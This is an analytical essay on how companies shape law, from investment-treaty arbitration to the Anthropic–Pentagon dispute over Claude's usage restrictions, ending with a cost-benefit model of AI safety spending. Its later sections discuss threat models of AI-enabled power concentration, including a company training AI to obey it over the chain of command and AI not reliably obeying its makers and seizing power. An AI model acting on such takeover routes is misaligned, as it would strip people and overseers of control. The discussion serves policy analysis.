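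**Treaties now protect contracts.** In 1929, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that any contract not made between states is governed by some country's law. A government that passed a law overriding such a contract might violate its own law, but usually not international law. Modern tribunals, however, treat most long-term contracts with a state as "investments" covered by a treaty.

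Some treaties contain an umbrella clause, in which a government promises to honour its commitments to investors. Tribunals have disagreed about whether a government that breaks a contract also breaches the treaty under such a clause. The Swiss company SGS, which inspected imports for several governments, brought similar claims over unpaid fees against three of them. The tribunal in the Pakistan case refused to turn ordinary contracts into treaty obligations. In the Philippines case, the tribunal accepted that failing to honour the contract could breach the treaty, but left it to Philippine courts to decide what the government owed. The Paraguay tribunal decided the whole claim itself, although the contract sent all disputes to local courts, and awarded SGS $39 million plus interest.

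Arato thinks fair and equitable treatment matters more, because it avoids most of these disagreements. His example is *Azurix v. Argentina*, in which a subsidiary of the American company Azurix had a 30-year contract to supply water in the province of Buenos Aires. After trouble with water pressure and an outbreak of algae, the province took measures against the company and eventually ended the contract. The tribunal rejected the claim under the umbrella clause because the contract was between the province and the subsidiary, while the case was between Argentina and the parent. But it accepted a claim of unfair treatment over the same contract, and in 2006 it awarded Azurix $165 million plus interest. Provincial officials had gone beyond protecting public health and urged customers not to pay their water bills, so the case is weaker evidence of how tribunals treat honest regulation than the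 size of the award might suggest.

**Investment tribunals protect property more strongly than national courts do.** Most legal systems let a government reduce the value of a business through general regulation without paying for it. Tribunals have often ordered compensation for such losses. Some consider only a rule's effect on the investor, not its purpose. In *Tecmed v. Mexico*, an influential 2003 award, the tribunal said that a foreign investor expects the government to act "free from ambiguity and totally transparently", a standard few governments could meet.

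*CMS Gas v. Argentina* shows how far this protection can reach. CMS, an American company, owned part of a gas pipeline business whose tariffs Argentina had promised to calculate in dollars. During the economic collapse of 2001 and 2002, Argentina converted the tariffs to pesos, which quickly lost most of their value. The tribunal found no expropriation, since CMS still had its investment, but in 2005 it awarded the company $133 million for unfair treatment. An annulment committee later found serious legal errors in how the tribunal handled Argentina's defence that it had acted in a national emergency, but said it had no power to correct them. Other tribunals hearing claims over the same crisis excused some or most of Argentina's actions.

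The usual justification for this extra protection is that foreigners can't vote and are therefore easy targets. There is also an economic argument that a company can't move a pipeline once it has built it, so a government that offered generous terms beforehand may be tempted to change them. A promise that outsiders can enforce makes the investment less risky. Arato accepts that foreigners can be vulnerable, but says large foreign investors often have considerable political influence, especially in poorer countries. He doesn't see why they should receive more protection than any country gives its own citizens.

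**Companies can choose their nationality.** A treaty between Bolivia and the Netherlands is meant to protect only Bolivian and Dutch investors. In 1999, Bolivia gave a 40-year water contract for the city of Cochabamba to Aguas del Tunari, a local company that the American engineering firm Bechtel controlled through a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. Bolivia had no investment treaty in force with the United States or the Cayman Islands. As protests against the contract grew, Bechtel added a Dutch company to the chain of ownership, above the Cayman subsidiary. After violent unrest in early 2000, Bolivia cancelled the contract, which had been in effect for five months. Aguas del Tunari then sued under the Dutch treaty.

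In 2005, two of the three arbitrators let the case proceed. The contract restricted transfers of shares in Aguas del Tunari itself, but they held that this didn't stop Bechtel from rearranging the companies above it. They found it enough that the Dutch company had the legal power to control Aguas del Tunari, even though Bechtel controlled the Dutch company. The dissenting arbitrator objected that this reading turned a promise to one country's investors into an "infinite offer to arbitrate" with anyone who could set up a company there. Bechtel and its partners dropped the claim in 2006 for a token payment, before the tribunal had decided whether Bolivia had done anything wrong.

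In *The Elastic Corporate Form in International Law* (2022), Arato finds that tribunals respect the separation between a parent and its subsidiary only some of the time. They respect it when a company wants to use a shell company's nationality. They also respect it when a subsidiary may be unable to pay legal costs, declining government requests to consider the parent's wealth. They disregard it when shareholders claim for harm done to a company they own, although national courts generally don't allow such claims. Arato thinks these approaches are alike in helping claimants. They also benefit arbitrators, who earn fees from cases, though he doesn't accuse any of them of acting for that reason.

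### Is this really lawmaking?

Together, the three doctrines let a company sign a contract under a country's own law, gain treaty protection afterwards, and then demand compensation if a later law reduces the contract's value. Arato calls the result "a form of public law in the private interest". A new environmental law usually overrides an ordinary contract between a government and a local firm, but if a treaty covers an otherwise identical contract, the government cannot use the new law as an excuse for breaking it.

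A company can't make these rules alone, because a government has to sign the contract. Arato argues that the company can still be a lawmaker, since states also make treaties by agreement and nobody concludes that only one of them is making law. That is a fair answer, but the company's power is narrower than the word "lawmaker" suggests, because the government can keep the new law in force if it pays compensation. How tightly a contract binds a government therefore depends on how much it would probably have to pay and how much it can afford.

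Companies have sometimes negotiated clauses that freeze the law for the length of a contract, and a government can ask for something in return, such as a larger share of the profits. Arato's more convincing complaint is that a treaty gives companies similar protection without negotiation. If a company gains that protection by changing its nationality after signing the contract, the government has no chance to ask for anything in return. Arato would have tribunals use the contract's own law to decide whether a government has broken the contract, and turn to the treaty only for the consequences, roughly as the tribunal did in the Philippines case. He would also be suspicious of any contract claim by a company that gained treaty protection after signing.

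### Losing claims and unpaid awards

Two cases brought by the tobacco company Philip Morris show the limits of these doctrines. Australia announced in April 2010 that it would require cigarettes to be sold in plain packs. In February 2011, the company's Hong Kong arm took over its Australian business and then sued Australia under a treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. The tribunal dismissed the case in December 2015 as an abuse of rights, because Philip Morris had reorganised when the dispute was already foreseeable. Bechtel's reorganisation might have had more trouble under that test, because protests were already under way.

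Philip Morris also sued Uruguay, which required health warnings to cover 80% of each pack and allowed only one version of each cigarette brand. This tribunal did rule on the merits, and in 2016 it rejected every claim. It held that governments deserve considerable deference on public health and that an investor can't expect regulation to stay the same unless the government has made a specific promise. It ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs. Even so, the case lasted six years, and Uruguay needed money from Michael Bloomberg's charity to help fight it.

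Winning an award doesn't guarantee payment either. Argentina refused for years to pay Azurix and CMS. Arato reports that it gave in when the World Bank made a large loan package conditional on settling several awards. The United States had also withdrawn trade preferences over the unpaid debts. In 2013, Argentina settled with bonds, at a discount of around 25% on what it owed, including interest. A determined government can therefore hold out and pay less, but doing so was expensive for Argentina because it needed foreign credit.

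### Who wins?

Investors had brought 1,463 known treaty cases by the end of 2025, including 56 that year, according to UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026*. The true total is higher because some arbitrations are secret. Since 2022, the number of new cases has stayed below the levels of 2015 to 2021. Concluded cases have ended as follows.

| Outcome | Share of concluded cases |
|---|---|
| State won | 38% |
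| Investor won compensation | 29% |
| Settled | 17% |
| Discontinued | 13% |
| State broke the treaty but owed no compensation | 3% |

Investors won money in about 41% of the cases that tribunals decided. A state that wins owes nothing, but it usually can't start a case against an investor, though it can sometimes bring counterclaims. Settlements are hard to classify because most of their terms are confidential and some may include payments or changes in policy.

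On average, successful investors receive about a quarter of what they claim. UNCTAD found that, even leaving out the most extreme cases, the average award from 2015 to 2024 was $234 million while the median was $40 million, so a few very large awards account for much of the money. Results also vary greatly by subject. Spain cut its subsidies for renewable energy after investors had built solar plants, and it lost 31 of the 43 concluded cases that followed.

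States have done better recently. ICSID tribunals awarded no damages in 70% of the cases they decided in the year to June 2026, compared with 55% over the centre's history, according to HSF Kramer's *ICSID Caseload Statistics 2026* (2026). The share was 51% the year before, but tribunals decide so few cases a year that the increase may be due to chance.

### Do governments hold back?

Regulatory chill is a government's decision to weaken, delay or drop a rule because it fears being sued. It could matter more than all the awards together, since threatening to sue costs a company very little. It is also very hard to measure, because a rule that nobody proposed leaves no record. A minister who drops a rule may have several reasons, or may blame a treaty for a decision actually driven by industry lobbying.

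The clearest example is probably New Zealand, which announced in 2013 that it would wait for the outcome of the Australian tobacco cases before bringing in plain packaging. It passed the law in 2016, after Philip Morris had lost. Canada's experience with the fuel additive MMT is harder to interpret. In 1998, facing a claim by the American manufacturer, Canada lifted its restrictions on the additive and paid the company $13 million. But a panel hearing a complaint by Canadian provinces had just ruled against the restrictions, so the government might have lifted them even without the company's claim.

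Systematic research on whether the threat of investment claims deters regulation gives mixed results. Christine Côté's 2014 doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics found no sign that governments exposed to such claims regulated health, safety and the environment less. Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott interviewed officials in Ontario for a 2016 study and found that ministries had changed how they vetted proposals to account for trade and investment disputes. These findings are compatible, because lawyers may alter the details of a rule, or stop it early, without noticeably affecting national statistics.

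Governments have continued to regulate. The Netherlands passed a law in 2019 to end the use of coal for electricity, and two energy companies sued but eventually discontinued their claims. Canada won two cases over Alberta's coal phase-out because the tribunals lacked jurisdiction. Regulatory chill seems most likely where a government is short of money or legal expertise, or where another country is already defending the same policy and waiting carries little political risk.

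### Can states get out?

Defenders of the system say that states agreed to these treaties and can leave them. Bolivia ended its treaty with the Netherlands after the Cochabamba case, and Ecuador, South Africa and Venezuela have withdrawn from treaties too. But many treaties protect existing investments for ten or twenty years after a state leaves. Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2016, and the British oil company Rockhopper sued Italy under it the following year over a ban on drilling near the coast.

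Arato adds that leaving one treaty achieves little if companies can restructure to use another. A country's domestic law can also contain an open offer to arbitrate. UNCTAD's *Investor–State arbitration under investment laws* (2025) reports that nine out of ten cases under such laws have been against developing economies. States did consent to arbitration, but often in a few vague words that tribunals later interpreted broadly, and withdrawing that consent takes a long time.

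Governments have had more success with new treaties. Among agreements with investment protections signed between 2021 and 2025, UNCTAD finds that 98% have no umbrella clause and 73% either exclude general regulation from indirect expropriation or omit that protection. Nearly half replace fair and equitable treatment with a closed list of duties or leave it out. These reforms will take effect slowly, because 85% of the treaties in force date from 2010 or earlier and most new claims still rely on the old ones.

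Tribunals have also begun to read treaties more narrowly, as the Philip Morris cases show. In 2015, Arato dismissed much of the tribunals' talk of deference to governments as being for show. The Uruguay award a year later is good evidence against such a sweeping view. But it doesn't bind later tribunals, and a government that wants to regulate can't know in advance which arbitrators it will face.

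Alvarez warns against assuming that treating companies as "subjects" or "legal persons" in international law will help hold them accountable, because companies might gain more new rights than duties from the label. American human rights advocates wanted courts to treat companies this way so that victims could sue them for atrocities. In 2003, a judge in a case over abuses in Sudan accepted that a company could be liable for genocide or torture, though the claim eventually failed for lack of proof.

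Arato largely agrees with him. Arato's concern is that companies can already make and enforce international obligations, while international law has hardly any rules for holding them responsible. He doesn't want to give companies a higher legal status, and his argument doesn't depend on how they are labeled.

### Digital rules and source code

Companies have already used investment treaties against digital regulation. Uber threatened Colombia with a claim after a regulator ordered it in December 2019 to stop operating there. In 2022, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei brought a case against Sweden, which had barred its equipment from 5G mobile networks on security grounds. Neither dispute was about AI regulation. Arbitrations and threats can both stay secret, so public records aren't enough to determine whether anyone has threatened a government over an AI law.

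Many treaties count intellectual property as an investment, and Philip Morris relied on its trademarks. A foreign AI developer could similarly argue that a duty to disclose training data destroys the value of its trade secrets. After the Uruguay decision, the developer would probably struggle to challenge a general safety law that applied equally to everyone. It would have a stronger case if the government had signed a long contract for a data centre and promised to keep particular rules unchanged. American developers can't normally use these treaties against California or Washington because the treaties protect foreign investors.

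Clauses on source code, the instructions that programmers write, affect AI inspection more directly. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars each government from demanding access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for selling or using another member's software. Regulators and courts may still require access for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, has a narrower ban that covers mass-market software but not software for critical infrastructure.

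A regulator investigating an accident could therefore probably inspect a developer's code under the North American agreement. A law requiring every developer to hand over its code before release would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, warned in a 2021 study that clauses like these could restrict the European Union's ability to oversee AI. The clauses still allow testers to run a model without seeing its code, which can reveal a great deal. It is also unclear whether the clauses cover a model's weights, since the model learns these numbers in training and no programmer writes them.

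Companies can't usually enforce source-code clauses themselves. A developer would have to persuade its home government to bring a trade dispute, and that government might want the same power to inspect foreign models. In October 2023, the United States withdrew its support for a ban on governments demanding source code in World Trade Organization talks, saying it needed room to regulate technology at home.

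## Can governments still overrule the leading AI companies?

Governments can put pressure on a company without passing a law that the company could challenge in court. They are large customers, they control exports, and in an emergency they may be able to take a company over. The hardest recent test of these powers is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It began because Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for two purposes.

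### Two forbidden uses

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a person's approval.

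In autumn 2025, officials asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal decisions and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions. He also thought that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put wording similar to "all lawful uses" into every AI contract.

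Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The Act, passed in 1950, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since they treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential.

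Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still discussing contract language with Amodei by email and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

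### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March, and they produced opposite results within a month of each other.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
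| Who can pose a supply-chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Exclusion upheld |

In San Francisco, Lin found little support for the government's security case. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each new version before using it. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Lin concluded that this distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism.

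Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and should have heard the company's side first. She also blocked the ban across federal agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But she did not order the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and noted that it could still choose another supplier.

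Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of an important system. His organisation, the America First Policy Institute, supports the administration. The concern is reasonable on its own terms, because a commander who doesn't know whether software will carry out an order has a problem even if the supplier means well.

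In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges took much the same view. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law, which covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that Katsas gave both words their dictionary meanings, so that to manipulate is to arrange or control skilfully and to deny is to decline to allow. By those definitions, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, however good its reasons.

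Katsas reasoned that each new version of Claude brings new training and that the Pentagon could not stay on old versions forever, so he did not need to find a secret switch. He also pointed out that Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once. However, the example that government lawyers kept raising before Lin came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

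A second incident, more relevant to war, occurred in January 2026, when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports in the court record connected the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question made officials doubt whether the software would keep working. Before the Pentagon acted, Amodei had told it that the company had no objection to that use.

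### Did the Pentagon punish speech?

To win a retaliation claim, a company must show that its speech caused the government's action. Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. His argument, quoted in Reason, depends on timing. Anthropic had argued for AI safeguards since its founding, and the Pentagon kept buying from it. In January 2026, Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the negotiations continued. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic rejected the contract term.

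This is good evidence that the refusal set off the exclusion, but weaker evidence that criticism played no part. In the memo that supplied the government's rationale, Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had raised the risk. A company that refused quietly might have lost its contract without being called a threat to national security. Lin's case, unlike Katsas's, also included Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, even in work unrelated to the military. A disagreement over one contract term explains that order much less well than it explains the exclusion.

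Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on different grounds. She thought the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not decide the speech claim. Because the law lists manipulation alongside sabotage and "maliciously" introducing unwanted functions, she concluded that the word means deliberate subversion by deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

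Her reading seems more natural. Many software licences restrict what customers may do, and it would be odd if Congress had made every supplier that enforces one a potential security risk without saying so. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's discussions suggest a narrower purpose. But the phrase "any person" helps the government, because the 2010 law uses "an adversary" and Congress chose broader words eight years later. Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older definition, so the two rulings are compatible.

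On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Its supporters included former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The request was still pending in mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its record of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

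### Who gave way?

Anthropic kept its two restrictions but says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The Pentagon removed a supplier it no longer wanted but did not get Claude on its own terms, and Hegseth never carried out his threat to compel the company.

The government could break with Anthropic because it had other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that none of them had raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal soon after talks with Anthropic collapsed. Replacing Claude was still awkward. Adam Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the model was supporting American operations in Iran around that time.

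In April 2026, Anthropic announced a plan to use a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. Senior White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on it, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. Less than two months earlier, Trump had told every agency to stop using the company's technology. This fits the idea that a company's power is better measured by how much others depend on it than by its size. The government was more accommodating where Anthropic had something that others lacked than where it could switch suppliers, and there it had been firm.

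The Pentagon used its power as a customer to try to remove two safety restrictions. A government that can overrule an AI company may use that power to weaken the safeguards on the company's products, so state power over these companies does not necessarily make AI safer.

### A promise at the White House

Four days after the appeals court's decision, Amodei signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Trump at the White House. The other signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and xAI's Elon Musk.

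The accord contains four voluntary steps. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), they include setting up "robust internal controls" and hiring an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work. Each company would also form a board committee to evaluate its internal and external auditors' reports. Companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

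Companies face no penalty for breaking the agreement, and no public agency is responsible for enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole effort. The signatories left open the possibility of Congress later turning the steps into law.

*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump also gave a market incentive argument for expecting companies to comply: "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, was more favourable and thought the accord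 balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety.

External audits could be useful even under a voluntary scheme, since an auditor may find problems that a company's staff have missed or prefer not to report. Their value depends largely on who chooses the auditor and who sees the results. Listed companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law requires those audits, the companies must publish their accounts, and a regulator created by Congress inspects the auditors. The accord places no comparable constraints on an AI company that dislikes its auditor's findings. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes sue a company for breaking public promises to consumers, though it would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust".

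In the Pentagon dispute, the administration excluded Anthropic from military work within a week of Hegseth's ultimatum. It could also have bargained hard with the accord's other signatories, several of which sell to the government, but it settled for a promise. The accord is therefore poor evidence that companies have become too strong to regulate, and better evidence that this administration wanted little regulation.

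### Controls on exports and a delay in Europe

China has taken a more direct approach to controlling where AI technology goes. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use one through a website or app. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and that new open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

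These are large exceptions, because Chinese developers have reached foreign users mainly through apps and models that anyone can download. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. But until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Officials can see from the registrations what companies plan to send abroad, and could tighten the rules later.

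The European Union, by contrast, has delayed its most demanding AI rules. Its AI Act imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on "high-risk" systems, including those that employers use to choose between job applicants. The main group of these duties was due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

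Companies had lobbied for a delay, but the European Commission also had a practical reason for one, since the technical standards for compliance were not ready. The same amendment bans AI apps that create fake nude images of people from December 2026. European lawmakers could still impose a ban when they agreed on the harm and could define it simply. Writing detailed duties for thousands of different systems took longer, and every delay gives companies another chance to change the rules.

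The states where AI developers are based have the strongest tools for overruling them. Segal reports that the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in large AI clusters in May 2025, and China 15%. Most other governments can fine a foreign developer or keep it out of their markets, but they cannot seize its data centres or order it to hand over a model. Segal warns that companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or regulation.

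### Could a company outgrow its own government?

The US government's advantage over Anthropic in 2026 might not last. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that the leading AI company could become too powerful for any government to control. She compares AI to cars, which the police need because criminals have them. As people use AI for hacking, fraud and eventually weapons, everyone else will need AI to defend themselves. If one company's AI were far better than all the others, the only adequate defence against it might be that company's own product.

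She describes two ways this could happen. The company might train its AI to put the company's values or its chief executive's orders above the normal chain of command, then sell it to the police and armed forces. Or it might keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the US military. Her conclusion depends on several assumptions.

1. **AI greatly speeds up AI research.** Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its closest rival. If AI makes research ten times faster, a three-month lead is worth 30 months of progress at the old pace. Cotra stresses that this depends on how fast the speed-up is. Research also requires computing power for experiments, which could hold it back.
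2. **The leader stays ahead.** Rivals must fail to catch up, steal the model or pool their resources. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years.
3. **Nobody else has an adequate defence.** Weaker AI systems, human experts and existing weapons would all have to be insufficient, even in combination. This is a demanding condition when the other side has nuclear weapons and an army.
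4. **The company controls its AI.** If the system doesn't reliably obey the company, the danger is that AI takes power from everyone, including its makers.
5. **The government doesn't stop it in time.** Officials would have to miss what was happening, misjudge it or hesitate until they could no longer act.

Each assumption is possible, but the argument needs all of them, so its conclusion is less likely than any one of them. However, a very fast speed-up would make it harder for rivals to catch up and give officials less time, so someone who accepts the first assumption should find the others more plausible.

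Cotra prefers two remedies over trying to keep several companies level with one another, because a close race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe. Governments could require companies to sell any model they use internally, which would stop the leader from keeping a private advantage. They could also require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to prevent anyone from secretly training a model to do otherwise. Outside inspectors would have to verify compliance with both requirements.

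Both remedies have problems. The first could force a company to sell a model that is too dangerous to release. The second resembles the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses", and Amodei's objection about surveillance also applies to it. A model that only obeys the law will not refuse a harmful use that the law doesn't yet forbid.

### One estimate of the danger

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Stefan Torges (2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. By control he means that they could choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody could remove them. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points.

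Torges says these are personal estimates. He combined gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut feelings, and added up the midpoints of wide ranges. For example, he puts the chance of an autocratic government overtaking the democracies in AI at 2% to 10%, which adds 6 points to the total. Most of the routes also depend on his guess that there is about a 70% chance that some country could gain a decisive advantage over all the others.

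The estimates also assume that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that it reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of both would lower Torges's 8% to 4%. Torges leaves out cases where power becomes concentrated without anyone deliberately seizing it.

The precise figures shouldn't carry much weight, but his reason for ranking company leaders below heads of government is worth taking seriously. A company's own state can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The company's offices and data centres are in some country's territory, and the data centres need electricity and a steady supply of chips. The dispute with Anthropic supports part of this argument. Hegseth went from an ultimatum to a formal designation in seven days, and most of the court review came months later.

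A government might still fail to recognize the danger in time. Segal thinks AI companies understand their technology better than regulators do, so a sudden advance could catch officials unprepared. The Pentagon knew about Anthropic's restrictions because they were in its contract. Officials would know much less if a company kept its best model secret, which is one reason disclosure laws could matter for national security as well as for consumers.

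Lower public spending on AI adds to the gap in knowledge between government and companies. Segal compares the $3.3 billion that the US government spent on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private US investment in AI in 2024. The figures are not directly comparable, because private investment pays for much besides research. Even so, a government that does little of the research itself has to rely heavily on companies to explain it. Segal advises the government to build a predictable relationship with the companies, and cites the Anthropic dispute as evidence that none exists.

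### What if the state takes over?

In a comment on Cotra's essay, Linch says that partial or full nationalisation of AI companies is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The president's officials might then decide which models to release and whose instructions the models follow. Linch adds that this would create its own dangers from concentrated power.

The US government has taken over private industries before, with mixed legal success. It ran the railways from December 1917 until 1920 under a 1916 law that Congress had passed with war in mind. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three, mainly because Congress had not given him that power. A president who wanted to take over an AI company would probably also need authorization from Congress,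 and the Constitution would require the government to pay for what it took.

Partial control would be easier. In August 2025 the federal government acquired a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act went further in one respect. Carrying it out would have left Anthropic in private hands but overridden the company's decisions about its product. Nobody knows whether a court would have let him use the Act to remove safety restrictions.

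Nationalisation would reduce the risk of a company escaping government control, but it could increase the risks that Torges considers larger. Most of his 23% estimate involves a head of government, and one of the two biggest routes is a democratic leader working with a leading AI company. Public ownership would make that partnership easier to arrange, because the leader could appoint the managers. Cotra's proposal for models that obey the law would therefore also be useful in a state-owned company, if the models refused unlawful orders from a president as well as from a chief executive.

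## When does it pay a company to make its AI safer?

President Trump expected AI companies to keep their White House promises because the companies themselves are at stake. A company that could lose everything in an accident does have a reason to be careful. How careful it will be depends on what it gains from each safety measure and on how its own losses compare with everyone else's.

The private return on safety is what a company itself gains from a safety measure, minus the cost. The gains come from extra sales, avoided losses and avoided penalties. Suppose a developer sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own, and spends $30 million to make it less likely to delete customers' files. The developer earns $20 million in profit from new contracts and avoids $15 million in refunds and lost customers and $5 million in fines. The private return is $10 million,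 so the measure pays. This calculation excludes any benefit to people who never bought the agent.

### A trillion-dollar accident

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its developer can lose at most $50 billion. Spending x on safety lowers that chance to 0.01 × exp(−x/c), where c is $100 million, so each extra $1 million removes about 1% of the remaining risk.

Leaving sales and fines aside, the company wants to minimise its spending plus its expected loss, which is the $50 billion multiplied by the chance of losing it. The expected loss starts at $500 million, and the first $1 million of spending cuts it by about $5 million. Once the expected loss has fallen to $100 million, another $1 million of spending cuts it by only $1 million, so the company stops there, having spent about $161 million. Someone who counted the whole $1 trillion would spend more.

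| | Counting the company's loss | Counting the whole harm |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible loss | $50 billion | $1 trillion |
| Best spending | $161 million | $461 million |
| Risk left | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Expected harm to everyone | $2 billion | $100 million |

The extra $300 million of spending would reduce the expected harm by $1.9 billion but save the company only $95 million. A company can therefore leave far too much risk in place even if its managers understand the danger perfectly and calculate correctly.

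These figures are invented, and nobody knows how quickly spending reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. In this example, the company leaves 20 times as much risk as it should because the harm is 20 times what it can lose. A company with less than $10 billion to lose would spend nothing, because even the first $1 million would save it less than $1 million.

Extra sales would narrow the gap. If every dollar of safety spending also brought in 50 cents of profit from new customers, the company would spend about $230 million and leave a risk of 0.1%. Higher damages after an accident would change nothing, since the company already loses all it can. But a fine imposed for poor precautions before any accident happens could work. Spending the full $461 million would leave the company about $205 million worse off, so it would be better off spending that much if spending less were certain to bring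 a fine larger than that loss.

### When a company can't pay

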